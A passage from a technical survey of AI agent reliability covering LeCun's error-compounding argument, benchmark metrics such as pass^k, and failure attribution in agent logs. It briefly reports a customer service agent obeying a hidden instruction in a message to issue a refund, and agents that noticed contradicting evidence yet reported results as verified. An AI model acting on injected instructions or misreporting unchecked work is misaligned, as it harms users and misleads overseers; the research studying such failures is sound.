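The best-known use of the product rule is an argument that autoregressive language models, which produce one token at a time based on the tokens before it, can't work for long outputs. In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) defines e as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially towards zero as n grows. LeCun concludes that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that this can't be fixed without a major redesign. LeCun, then Meta's chief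 AI scientist, repeated the verdict at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, separates the algebra, which is correct, from its three premises:

- Constant rate: e is the same for every token.
- Independence: an error at one token does not change the chance of an error at another.
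- No recovery: once an answer has left the set of correct answers, it never returns.

LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Fridman asked whether a model might return to correct answers after a mistake, since the training data presumably contain more truth than error. LeCun said no, because developers can train a model on the questions people commonly ask, but the set of possible prompts is so large that training covers only a tiny part of it.

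The forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a fuller defence of the premise that a model cannot recover from an error. A model learns from text that people wrote, but when it generates an answer it continues text that it partly wrote itself. In a chess commentary, it may write that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model has seen no examples of how to continue after one. It continues as if the queen were gone, and its next moves make even less sense. On this view, halving the error rate "merely doubles" the length of a coherent answer. Sinha and colleagues draw their optimistic conclusion from the same relation. How impressive a doubling looks depends on how often the error rate is halved.

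### Replies to LeCun

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, deny the constant rate. In their account, only a small share of tokens, which they call key tokens, depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world. A name or a "not" can be a key token. Most others follow from grammar and the words around them, and become easier to predict as the text grows. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, the chance of a correct answer is about

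(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key is the error rate of key tokens and e_non the much lower rate of the rest.

Unequal failure rates alone do not prevent exponential decay, as the example with the splitting call suggests. Whether the decay is exponential depends on how k grows with n. The table uses assumed failure rates of 1% for key tokens and zero for the others.

| Number of key tokens | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 100,000 tokens |
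|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 40% | Practically 0% |
| Square root of n | 72% | 4% |
| Ten for every tenfold increase in length | 74% | 61% |
| Fixed at 30 | 74% | 74% |

Arbuzov and colleagues most directly cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text are key tokens. If that share holds at every length, the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially. They hypothesize that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, arguing that even a book-length argument needs only a limited number of critical decisions. This is plausible for a text that elaborates on one idea, but less so for a program in which every function can have its own bug. Their argument also requires e_non to keep falling. If it stayed at one in 100,000, errors on ordinary tokens alone would bring the chance of a correct answer below half after about 69,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues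 acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

They also deny that errors are independent. A mistake at a key token can send the model down a wrong path, where later tokens stay consistent with the mistake and the answer is fluent but wrong. This describes inherited failure well, but it does not rebut LeCun's argument, because the errors cluster after a first error that has already made the answer incorrect. Correct answers are more common than the product rule predicts only under another kind of dependence, in which errors are concentrated in hard answers and easy answers are free of them.

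The most direct reply is that errors aren't permanent. A commenter on the forum post, whom Arbuzov and colleagues identify as the writer Gwern, points out that a model which reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of error can therefore fall as the output gets longer. This seems logically right to me, but it still matters how often models correct their errors.

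 As the three-state model shows, a system that repairs most of its errors but not all of them still decays exponentially, only more slowly.

Another commenter defended part of the argument by distinguishing errors from unfamiliarity. Even slight differences between a model's token choices and human writing add up, so the text becomes exponentially less probable as human writing as it gets longer. The model then has to continue text unlike anything in its training data. The post's author accepts the mathematics but argues that improbable text need not be wrong, as long as each step makes sense given the ones before it.

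Miranda proposes to settle the matter by measuring how often a system succeeds at different output lengths and comparing the product rule with a two-state model, in which an answer can leave the correct path and return to it. No failure is permanent in the two-state model, so its success rate levels off. A curve that levels off would count against LeCun's premises, but an exponential curve would not confirm them. With the parameters used above, a system that repairs ten out of eleven errors produces almost the same curve as one that makes a fatal error on 0.18% of its steps and repairs nothing. Distinguishing the two systems also requires counting the errors within the runs.

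Miranda's proposal concerns models that work with a verifier, such as a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. When the verifier rejects a step, the system can go back and try again. LeCun might not regard success with a verifier as refuting his argument. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes systems that generate many candidates and use a separate network to pick the best, and calls them "no longer pure LLMs". He lists three limitations of language models there, and the exponential formula is not among them, though he still regards the approach as essentially a dead end, as Brown University (2026) reported from a talk. But an argument that applies only to models that generate text without any checking has little bearing on agents, which can run their code, read the error message and try again.

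## Metrics for the reliability of a whole run

Developers measure how often whole runs succeed by testing a system on a benchmark, a set of tasks with a way to grade the results. They usually report the average success rate, but two systems with the same average can behave very differently. For example, an erratic system might have a 0.7 chance of success on every task, while a steady system always solves the same 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

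| Metric | Erratic system | Steady system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass@5: at least one of five runs succeeds | 0.998 | 0.70 |
| pass^5: all five runs succeed | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Chance that two runs of a task have the same outcome | 0.58 | 1 |

The erratic system is better for someone who can tell good results from bad ones and retry. Someone who needs the same request to turn out the same way every time is better off with the steady system, provided they can find out which tasks it can't do.

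### Mean success rate and partial credit

If a developer runs each of M tasks N times and task i succeeds cᵢ times, the mean success rate is the average of cᵢ/N over the M tasks. This estimate is unbiased and is the natural choice when each task comes up once and all failures are about equally serious. It doesn't show whether the same tasks fail each time. It also depends on how long the tasks are, so some evaluators report a time horizon instead. Runs that crash have to stay in the count, as they do in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), because leaving them out would make an unstable system look better.

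Partial credit replaces success or failure with a score between 0 and 1. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses the formula

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness),

where α and β are weights. Completion measures how fully the agent met the objective, and safety whether it kept to the rules. Robustness is the share of failing tools from which the agent later got a successful response. Because safety multiplies the rest, a run with a safety score of zero gets nothing, however much work the agent did.

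Partial credit makes sense when incomplete work is useful, such as a literature search that finds eight of ten relevant papers. It makes less sense for task A, the company's energy total, because one misread report makes the total wrong but leaves 10 of the 13 outputs right, for a score of 77%.

An average score also hides how bad the worst runs are. If nine runs out of ten score 1 and the tenth scores 0, the average is 0.9, the same as if all ten had scored 0.9. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) therefore adds the lowest score, the average of the worst 20% of runs, and the share of runs that reach a threshold such as 0.9. The worst 20% average 0.5 when one run scores 0, and 0.9 when all ten score 0.9. The lowest score tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so it is only comparable between systems with the same number of runs.

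### pass@k and pass^k

For a task on which each run independently succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful run, such as a proof checker or a good set of software tests. Without that, a user with five answers doesn't know which one to use. With a large k, pass@k mostly counts the tasks that the system has any chance of solving, and hides how many attempts they take.

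pass^k suits services that handle the same request many times. Yao and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer service agents, which talk to simulated customers and change records in a database. The benchmark compares the final state of the database with the correct one. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 there was below 25%.

The obvious way to estimate pass^k is to raise the observed success rate to the power k, but this gives too high a figure on average. For the erratic system, the true pass^5 is 0.17, but with ten runs per task the obvious estimate averages 0.24. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the obvious method in effect draws k runs with replacement, so it can count one lucky run several times. The unbiased estimators draw without replacement.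 With c successes in N runs, they are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) counts combinations as before and is zero if b is larger than a. For seven successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 21/252, or 0.08, whereas 0.7⁵ is 0.17. Both estimators need at least k runs of each task.

Evaluators have to make the estimate for each task and then average the results. Raising the steady system's overall success rate to the fifth power would give 0.17, although its pass^5 is 0.70. In general, a mean success rate of m only limits pass^k to between mᵏ and m, and pass@k to between m and 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. The erratic and steady systems are at the two extremes of these ranges. GPT-4o's 61% success rate was consistent with a pass^8 anywhere from 2% to 61%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer agents on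 reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs, so their average pass^5 must be between about 70% and 93%.

pass^k describes repeats of one task, so it does not give the chance of getting k different tasks right. If someone picks five tasks at random, both example systems solve all five with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%.

Reporting the metrics together can show how a system has improved. Milletarì and Kundu tested the model Qwen-3.8-27b on 507 business tasks in five areas, before and after extra training that rewarded successful runs. The success rate, averaged over the areas, rose from 52% to 61%. The difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same, but the estimates of pass^k improved. The training seems to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve, without enabling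 it to solve many new ones.

### Consistency, severity and confidence

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions. The metrics are based on how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess reliability.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
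| | Action types | Whether runs use similar proportions of each kind of action |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and other resources vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats or tools, divided by normal accuracy |
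| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for runs that succeed |
| | Brier score | Squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation of the rules |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

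The simplest measure of outcome consistency is the chance that two runs of a task have the same outcome, p² + (1 − p)². Its unbiased estimator is the share of pairs of runs that agree, (C(c, 2) + C(N − c, 2)) / C(N, 2). A system that fails every time scores 1, so this measure is hard to interpret without the success rate. *SEATauBench* (2026) instead divides pass^3 by the mean success rate. This prevents a system that always fails from getting a good score, but the ratio still depends on accuracy. It is 0.81 for a system with a 0.9 chance of success on every task and 0.49 for one with a 0.7 chance, though neither system's chance varies from task to task.

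Rabanser and colleagues use their own formula for outcome consistency, and the version in their February 2026 preprint is flawed. For each task, it divides the sample variance of the outcomes by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the observed success rate, and subtracts the result from 1. With K runs that each either succeed or fail, the ratio is K/(K − 1) whenever the outcomes are mixed. With five runs, every task with mixed outcomes therefore scores −0.25, however many runs succeeded. In a later version of the paper, they thank four readers for spotting a mistake in the calculation of outcome consistency. The range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave in *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, may therefore be unreliable.

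Rabanser and colleagues measured severity by having GPT-4o read the record of each run and grade any violations. A low-severity violation weighs 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, and only the worst violation in a task counts. The overall risk is the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average weight in those tasks. This is useful for comparing systems whose failures differ in severity, but it can hide the worst cases. Sixteen low-severity violations in 100 tasks give a risk of 0.04, and so do eight low-severity and two high-severity ones. If a high-severity violation means a deleted database, the number of violations at each level matters more than the weighted total.

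A system's confidence is useful if it tells people which results to check. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort the N results into groups by stated confidence and calculate

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in group b − mean confidence in group b|,

where n_b is the number of results in group b. If the steady system stated 70% confidence every time, its calibration would be perfect, but nobody could tell the tasks it solves from the ones it doesn't. Discrimination catches this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half, so constant confidence scores only 0.5. The Brier score combines both properties by averaging (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It would be 0.21 for the steady system with constant confidence, and zero if the system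 stated 100% on tasks it solves and 0% on the rest.

The agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested did badly on both properties. They succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence varied with the number of errors from their tools, but that number was unrelated to whether they succeeded. No agent seemed to do better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. Someone who checked every result with a confidence below 50% would have spent most of the time on correct ones.

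### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues applied their metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 GAIA tasks, which involve searching the web and working with files, and 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench. The other 24 were left out because earlier research had found errors in them. Each model did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

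Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some did much worse when an instruction was reworded. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

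One objection is that reliability lags behind accuracy partly because of how the metrics are defined. If a system's chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50%, the chance that two runs agree falls from 82% to 50%, even though users would prefer the improved system. The blog post acknowledges that the metrics were designed so that accuracy gains would not automatically raise them. It uses accuracy to describe how often a system fails and reliability to describe how it fails. That distinction is sensible, but it means that users may face fewer failures even when the reliability score stays flat.

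Another objection is that sufficiently accurate systems will be reliable anyway. At a mean success rate of 93%, two runs of the same task must agree at least 87% of the time. Nadgir and colleagues found that the most accurate of their five agents was also the most consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In the blog post, they estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern.

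How the metrics are combined is also debatable. The overall score leaves out safety because an average could hide rare but severe failures. This is reasonable, but an average of the other dimensions can also hide a weakness, for example when an agent copes well with broken tools but can't tell when it is wrong. Some dimensions may not even be desirable, since people who use an agent for brainstorming want different answers each time. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choices are subjective and that users can weight or drop dimensions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids a combined score and sets a minimum acceptable result for each metric before the tests begin. That seems better than an average for deciding whether to deploy an agent.

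### Runs of the same task are not independent data

With 100 tasks and five runs of each, a developer has 500 results, but these contain less information about new tasks than 500 results from different tasks would. If a task is unusually hard, all five of its runs are likely to fail. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the mean success rate, for M tasks with N runs each, as

τ² / M + E[p(1 − p)] / (M × N),

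where τ² is the variance of the success probability p between tasks and E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance of a single run within a task. More runs per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

For the erratic system, every task has the same p, so τ² is zero and the 95% confidence interval is about 70% ± 4 percentage points. For the steady system, all the variation is between tasks, so the interval is wider, about ± 9 points. Treating the 500 results as independent would give ± 4 points for both. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 0.073, but treating the runs as independent gave 0.025.

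A practical way to get the right interval is to resample whole tasks. *Trajectory-Level Speculation* does this for the difference between two systems. It draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each drawn task, and calculates the difference, repeating the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This assumes that the benchmark's tasks are like a random sample of the tasks that matter. If the only question is how a system does on those particular tasks, variation between tasks no longer adds uncertainty, and more runs can make the interval as narrow as one likes.

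### Rare failures

Suppose a system has completed n runs without failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Showing with this confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without failure. If one run fails, it takes about 4,700 runs in total.

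Even a good system can fail such a test. A system with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 runs. Small benchmarks can't show high reliability. One agent in Nadgir and colleagues' study solved all 39 tasks, but the 95% interval for its success rate extended down to 91%.

The 3,000 runs also have to be on different tasks. If failures are concentrated in tasks that a system never solves, 30 clean runs on each of 100 tasks count as only 100 observations, which raises the bound from 0.1% to 3%.

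Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made the same kind of argument about life-critical software, such as flight control. A typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run more than a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years to produce one failure. Extrapolating from the decline in failures as programmers fix bugs doesn't solve the problem. In one example, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take 42 years, even with tests running a thousand times faster than normal operation.

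In a longer version, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Many systems built from model calls are closer to this case than to flight control, since developers can run many copies at once. But they also point out that someone has to check whether each output is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. Checking 3,000 energy totals by hand would mean reading 27,000 reports.

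### Testing nodes instead of whole runs

Testing nodes separately doesn't reduce the number of calls needed for task A. By the union bound, the total is wrong in at most one run in 1,000 if each of the 13 nodes fails in at most one call in 13,000. If all the nodes were interchangeable, showing that they meet this failure rate would take about 39,000 clean calls, the same number as in 3,000 whole runs. Leaves and adding nodes do different jobs, so in practice each kind would need its own test.

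The savings look much larger for task B, the verdict on the drug. The earlier estimate of one wrong verdict in 240,000 runs assumed that ordinary code counts all the votes and that each leaf fails independently 2% of the time. A few thousand calls are enough to measure the 2% fairly well, whereas confirming the estimate directly would take about 720,000 runs without a wrong verdict. But if the leaves can fail together in any pattern, the same 2% failure rate per leaf could produce a wrong verdict in anywhere from zero to 4.5% of runs.

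Butler and Finelli described this problem for software in which three separately written programs vote on each output. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours. If failures are independent, two programs fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But suppose two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year-long test would most likely show no joint failures, so the engineers might assume independence and underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300. They can only rule out joint failures by testing for them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

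Node tests could replace whole runs only if the developer tested each node on the inputs it receives in real runs, including wrong ones from other nodes, and knew how often nodes fail together on the same task. The rule for combining outputs would also have to be exact, and the split would have to cover the whole task, since node tests can't reveal a site that no leaf was asked to read. Most of this information comes from running the whole tree. Node tests are still useful for finding weak calls and for checking a change to one node without rerunning the whole tree, but a claim about the whole system's failure rate must be based on whole runs.

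## Finding the call that caused a failure

When developers test nodes separately, they choose the inputs. Real runs contain the inputs that nodes actually receive, but they can be used to measure each node's failure rate only if someone can tell which node failed. Researchers call identifying that node "failure attribution". Many failed runs contain several mistakes, so the result depends on how "the node that failed" is defined.

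### First error, origin step and decisive step

Someone who points to the step where a run went wrong may mean any of three things:

- The first error is the earliest step that contains a mistake of its own, whether or not the mistake mattered.
- The origin step is the earliest step at which the run deviated in a way that led to its failure.
- The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success.

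In the following invented log, an agent has to find out how much one of the company's sites, a factory in Poland, spent on energy in 2025. The answer has to be in euros.

| Step | Action | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the 2024 report | Wrong year |
| 2 | It sees the date and opens the 2025 report | Repairs step 1 |
| 3 | It writes in its notes that all reports are in euros | It has not checked |
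| 4 | It opens the page with the total, 900,000, under the heading "in zlotys" | Correct |
| 5 | It returns 900,000 euros | Wrong currency |
| 6 | A checking call compares the figure with the report and approves it | Misses the heading |

The first error is step 1, which did no harm. The origin is step 3, where the false belief about the currency enters. To find the decisive step, a developer has to know how the run would have ended if a given step had been different. Suppose the developer restores the run to its state before step 3, leaves out the note and lets the agent continue ten times. The agent still overlooks the heading in nine of the ten runs, so correcting step 3 usually doesn't prevent the failure. When the developer instead replaces step 5 with a conversion into euros, all ten runs succeed, which makes step 5 the decisive step.

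*CausalFlow* (2026) defines this kind of test formally: replace step t of a failed run with an alternative, carry out all later steps again, and see whether the failure becomes a success. Since runs vary, a correction usually changes only the chance of success. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore measure the effect of a replacement action a′ at step t as

effect = success rate after a′ at step t − success rate after the original action at step t.

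The second term is a placebo. It removes the successes that the agent would have had on a second try without any help.

The step where the damage becomes visible may not be the step that caused it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issues the refund appears to be the cause, but it only carries out the decision made in the previous step.

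### The first wrong step in written reasoning

First errors are the easiest of the three to find, because a reader can check each step against the earlier ones without asking what would have happened otherwise. ProcessBench, a benchmark from December 2024, tests whether models can name the earliest wrong step in a mathematical solution.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested whether finding the faulty step requires reading the text. They compared attribution methods with rules that ignore the content, such as always naming the first, middle or last step. On mathematical solutions, including 2,221 from ProcessBench, the best of these rules did only about 1.1 times as well as random guessing. Attribution methods reliably beat such a rule in six of 30 comparisons, all of which involved language models judging ProcessBench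 solutions. Models can therefore find some first errors in mathematics by reading the steps.

The first error in a chain may not cause a failure. Counting first errors therefore measures how often a chain is free of errors, which is what the product rule predicts, rather than how often it gives the right answer.

### Who&When

Agent logs are harder to judge because they contain searches, messages and actions as well as arguments. Who&When, published in 2025, was the first benchmark for finding the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step in such logs. It consists of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, which had to answer questions using the web, files and code. Software had assembled the team in 126 of the runs. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and their logs are much longer. Three annotators labelled the logs and were uncertain about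 15% to 30% of their labels.

The benchmark's creators tried three ways of using a language model for the same job. The first gave the model the whole log at once. The second showed it one step at a time and asked after each whether the decisive mistake had happened. The third was a binary search, in which the model repeatedly chose the half of the remaining log that it judged to contain the mistake. The best accuracies were 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step. Naagarajan and Streif point out that, on one of the two groups of logs, always naming the last step would have been more accurate than even the best method for identifying the step.

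Finding the call is difficult partly because the logs record what each agent wrote but not the input it received, so a reader often can't tell whether an agent made a mistake or passed one on. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When logs. They collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs and system descriptions. An agent that searched these records found the labelled step in 30% of cases, but in only 17% without the inputs and descriptions.

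Some labels also identify the wrong kind of cause. In the 25 Magentic-One runs described earlier, a content filter blocked the orchestrator and the software supplied the answer. Wang and colleagues found that the annotators had blamed another agent for 21 of them. A method that correctly identified the crash would lose points on those 21 runs.

### Results in 2026

Newer models do much better with a simple prompt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on parts of Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The highest overall score in the table comes from DuoTrace, a filter that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*. They trained a neural network to reconstruct the steps of successful runs, so it reconstructs unusual steps badly. The filter passes the 20% of steps with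 the worst reconstructions, along with their neighbours, to a language model that makes the final choice. In the highest-scoring version, an existing attribution method called CORRECT made that choice.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
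| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72% | 59% | 72% | 31% |

Over all 184 logs, CORRECT with DuoTrace found the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the percentages in Zheng and colleagues' paper suggest that they tested on only 63 short and 28 long logs. If so, 39% means 11 of the 28 long logs, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 58%.

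Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of seven small models to pick out the labelled step. For Qwen 7B, this raised step accuracy on the short logs from 13% to 48%. They conclude that the models' activations contain more information about the failing step than their answers do. That is plausible, but the classifier was trained on the benchmark's labels, so it may partly have learned where annotators tend to place them.

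Automatic attribution can now give a developer a short list of calls that may have caused a failure. On short logs, its first choice is right about half the time. On long logs, it still misses the labelled step in about six cases out of ten, so estimating failure rates for nodes still requires human checks. Some labels are doubtful, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error is due to the models.

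### Where errors enter

Wang and colleagues looked for the origin step instead. Of their 95 failed runs, 88 came from Who&When. The language model Claude annotated the runs, reading each log in full and filling in 38 fields without seeing the human labels.

In the Who&When runs, the origin came at a median of 0.18 of the run's length, and the median distance from the origin to the visible failure was 0.67 of the run. The origin matched the human-labelled decisive step in 40 of the 88 runs. It came before that step in 37, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the decisive step acted on it, as in steps 3 and 5 of the invented log. In the other 11 runs, the origin came after the labelled step. Most of those labels marked a real mistake that the agents later repaired, and a different fault caused the failure.

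In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had this evidence in its input but did not use it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in the other 19. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged some deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief.

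These figures are tentative because they rest on one language model's labels. The step Claude labelled as the origin was within one step of the human-labelled decisive step in 59% of the Who&When runs. The study also has no successful runs for comparison, and those may contain many ignored warnings too. Contradictory evidence is easier to notice when the reader knows that the run failed.

### Why several steps can be equally decisive

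In the invented log, a checking call approved the wrong figure at step 6. If it had rejected the figure, the agent could have corrected it, so fixing step 6 would also have saved the run. The definition above picks step 5 only because it is earlier. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. When a checking call is meant to catch a mistake, the run can still recover until that call misses it, so their definition would pick step 6. Their definition suits a developer who wants to know whether the checks work, but the earlier step is more useful for improving the agent.

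Annotators also disagree about what the agents should have done. One may think a team should have searched the web first, and another that writing code was a reasonable start. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently judge every step of 289 logs. All three experts agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them considered a cause of the failure. Two agreed on 27.8%, and a single expert chose the remaining 56.1%.

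They argue that scores on Who&When are low mainly because it allows only one right answer. To test this, they ranked steps by how many experts chose them and compared that ranking with one built from a model's repeated answers. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, the best single model scored 0.44 on the long logs and random guessing scored 0.13. Models are clearly better than chance on this measure, but a score of 0.44 could still include many real mistakes. Scoring one expert against the others would help show how many.

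Some failures have no decisive step, and others can't be fixed by correcting a single step. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. In other runs, the agent stops too early. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failures by a small Llama model on the customer service tasks of τ-bench, and looked for the first change to the database that made the task impossible to complete. They found one in only 66 runs (11%). For the rest, they had to label the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step. Always choosing the last step, without reading the log, was therefore correct 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of τ-bench failures.

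### Replaying a run from a chosen step

*FALAT* (2026), an attribution method, has a language model classify steps as root causes, carriers of an earlier error, symptoms or contributing mistakes, and judge whether correcting only one step would make the final answer right. Replay tests this directly by correcting the suspected step, rerunning the steps after it and checking the final answer.

The difficulty is keeping everything before the chosen step fixed. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) record every response from a model or tool. When they restart the system, they feed it the recorded responses up to the chosen step and let it run live from there. Across 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems, these replays reproduced the original failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% for complete restarts. A success after a complete restart is therefore weak evidence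 that a proposed repair works, since the original mistake may not have happened again. A single correction at a suspicious step repaired 20.1% of the failures, compared with at most 6.9% for up to three complete restarts, with or without feedback on the failed answer.

Canale and Soulis used replay to score how well models diagnose failures. They had small models handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. They then selected 62 failures that the same model rarely avoided on a second try, with an average of 66 steps. Thirteen models, including two that had produced some of these failures, each read the logs, chose a step and supplied one replacement action. The original agent then continued from that point five times, so no annotator had to decide which step was right.

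The placebo was essential because 28% of continuations succeeded when the researchers picked a step at random and replayed the agent's own action, without correcting anything. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. The differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably, and 5 of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

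The models traced the failure of one run to different steps, and repairs at two of those steps worked. In that run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and four or five of the five continuations then succeeded, compared with one for the placebo. Two models made the agent look up an order at step 34, and three continuations succeeded, compared with none for the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed, although three succeeded with the original action.

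Replay measures whether a correction works, and a correction can work without addressing the original cause. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy and supplying the right amount are both valid repairs. A replacement action can also do part of the agent's work, so a high score may reflect skill at the task as well as at diagnosis. Knowing that the run failed also raises the score. On the same 62 runs, GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points when it read the complete log, but by only 31 when it watched each run step by step and could intervene once.

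Replay can also supply labels for training and testing. *AgenTracer* labeled failed runs using replays and deliberately inserted faults, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters that beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18%. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs exactly up to a certain step, then inserted a failure, which produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. This removes doubt about the labels, but inserted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make on their own.

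### From labels to failure rates

Once the decisive step in each failed run is labeled, a developer can calculate the failure rate per step by dividing the number of failed runs by the number of steps, leaving out steps after the decisive one, when the run was already lost. Suppose an agent does 100 runs of 50 steps each, 30 runs fail, and each failed run has one decisive step, on average step 24. Leaving out the later steps of the failed runs gives 4,220 steps and a failure rate of 0.71% per step, from which the product rule correctly predicts that 30% of runs fail. Dividing by all 5,000 steps would give a rate of 0.60% and a prediction of 26%, which is too low.

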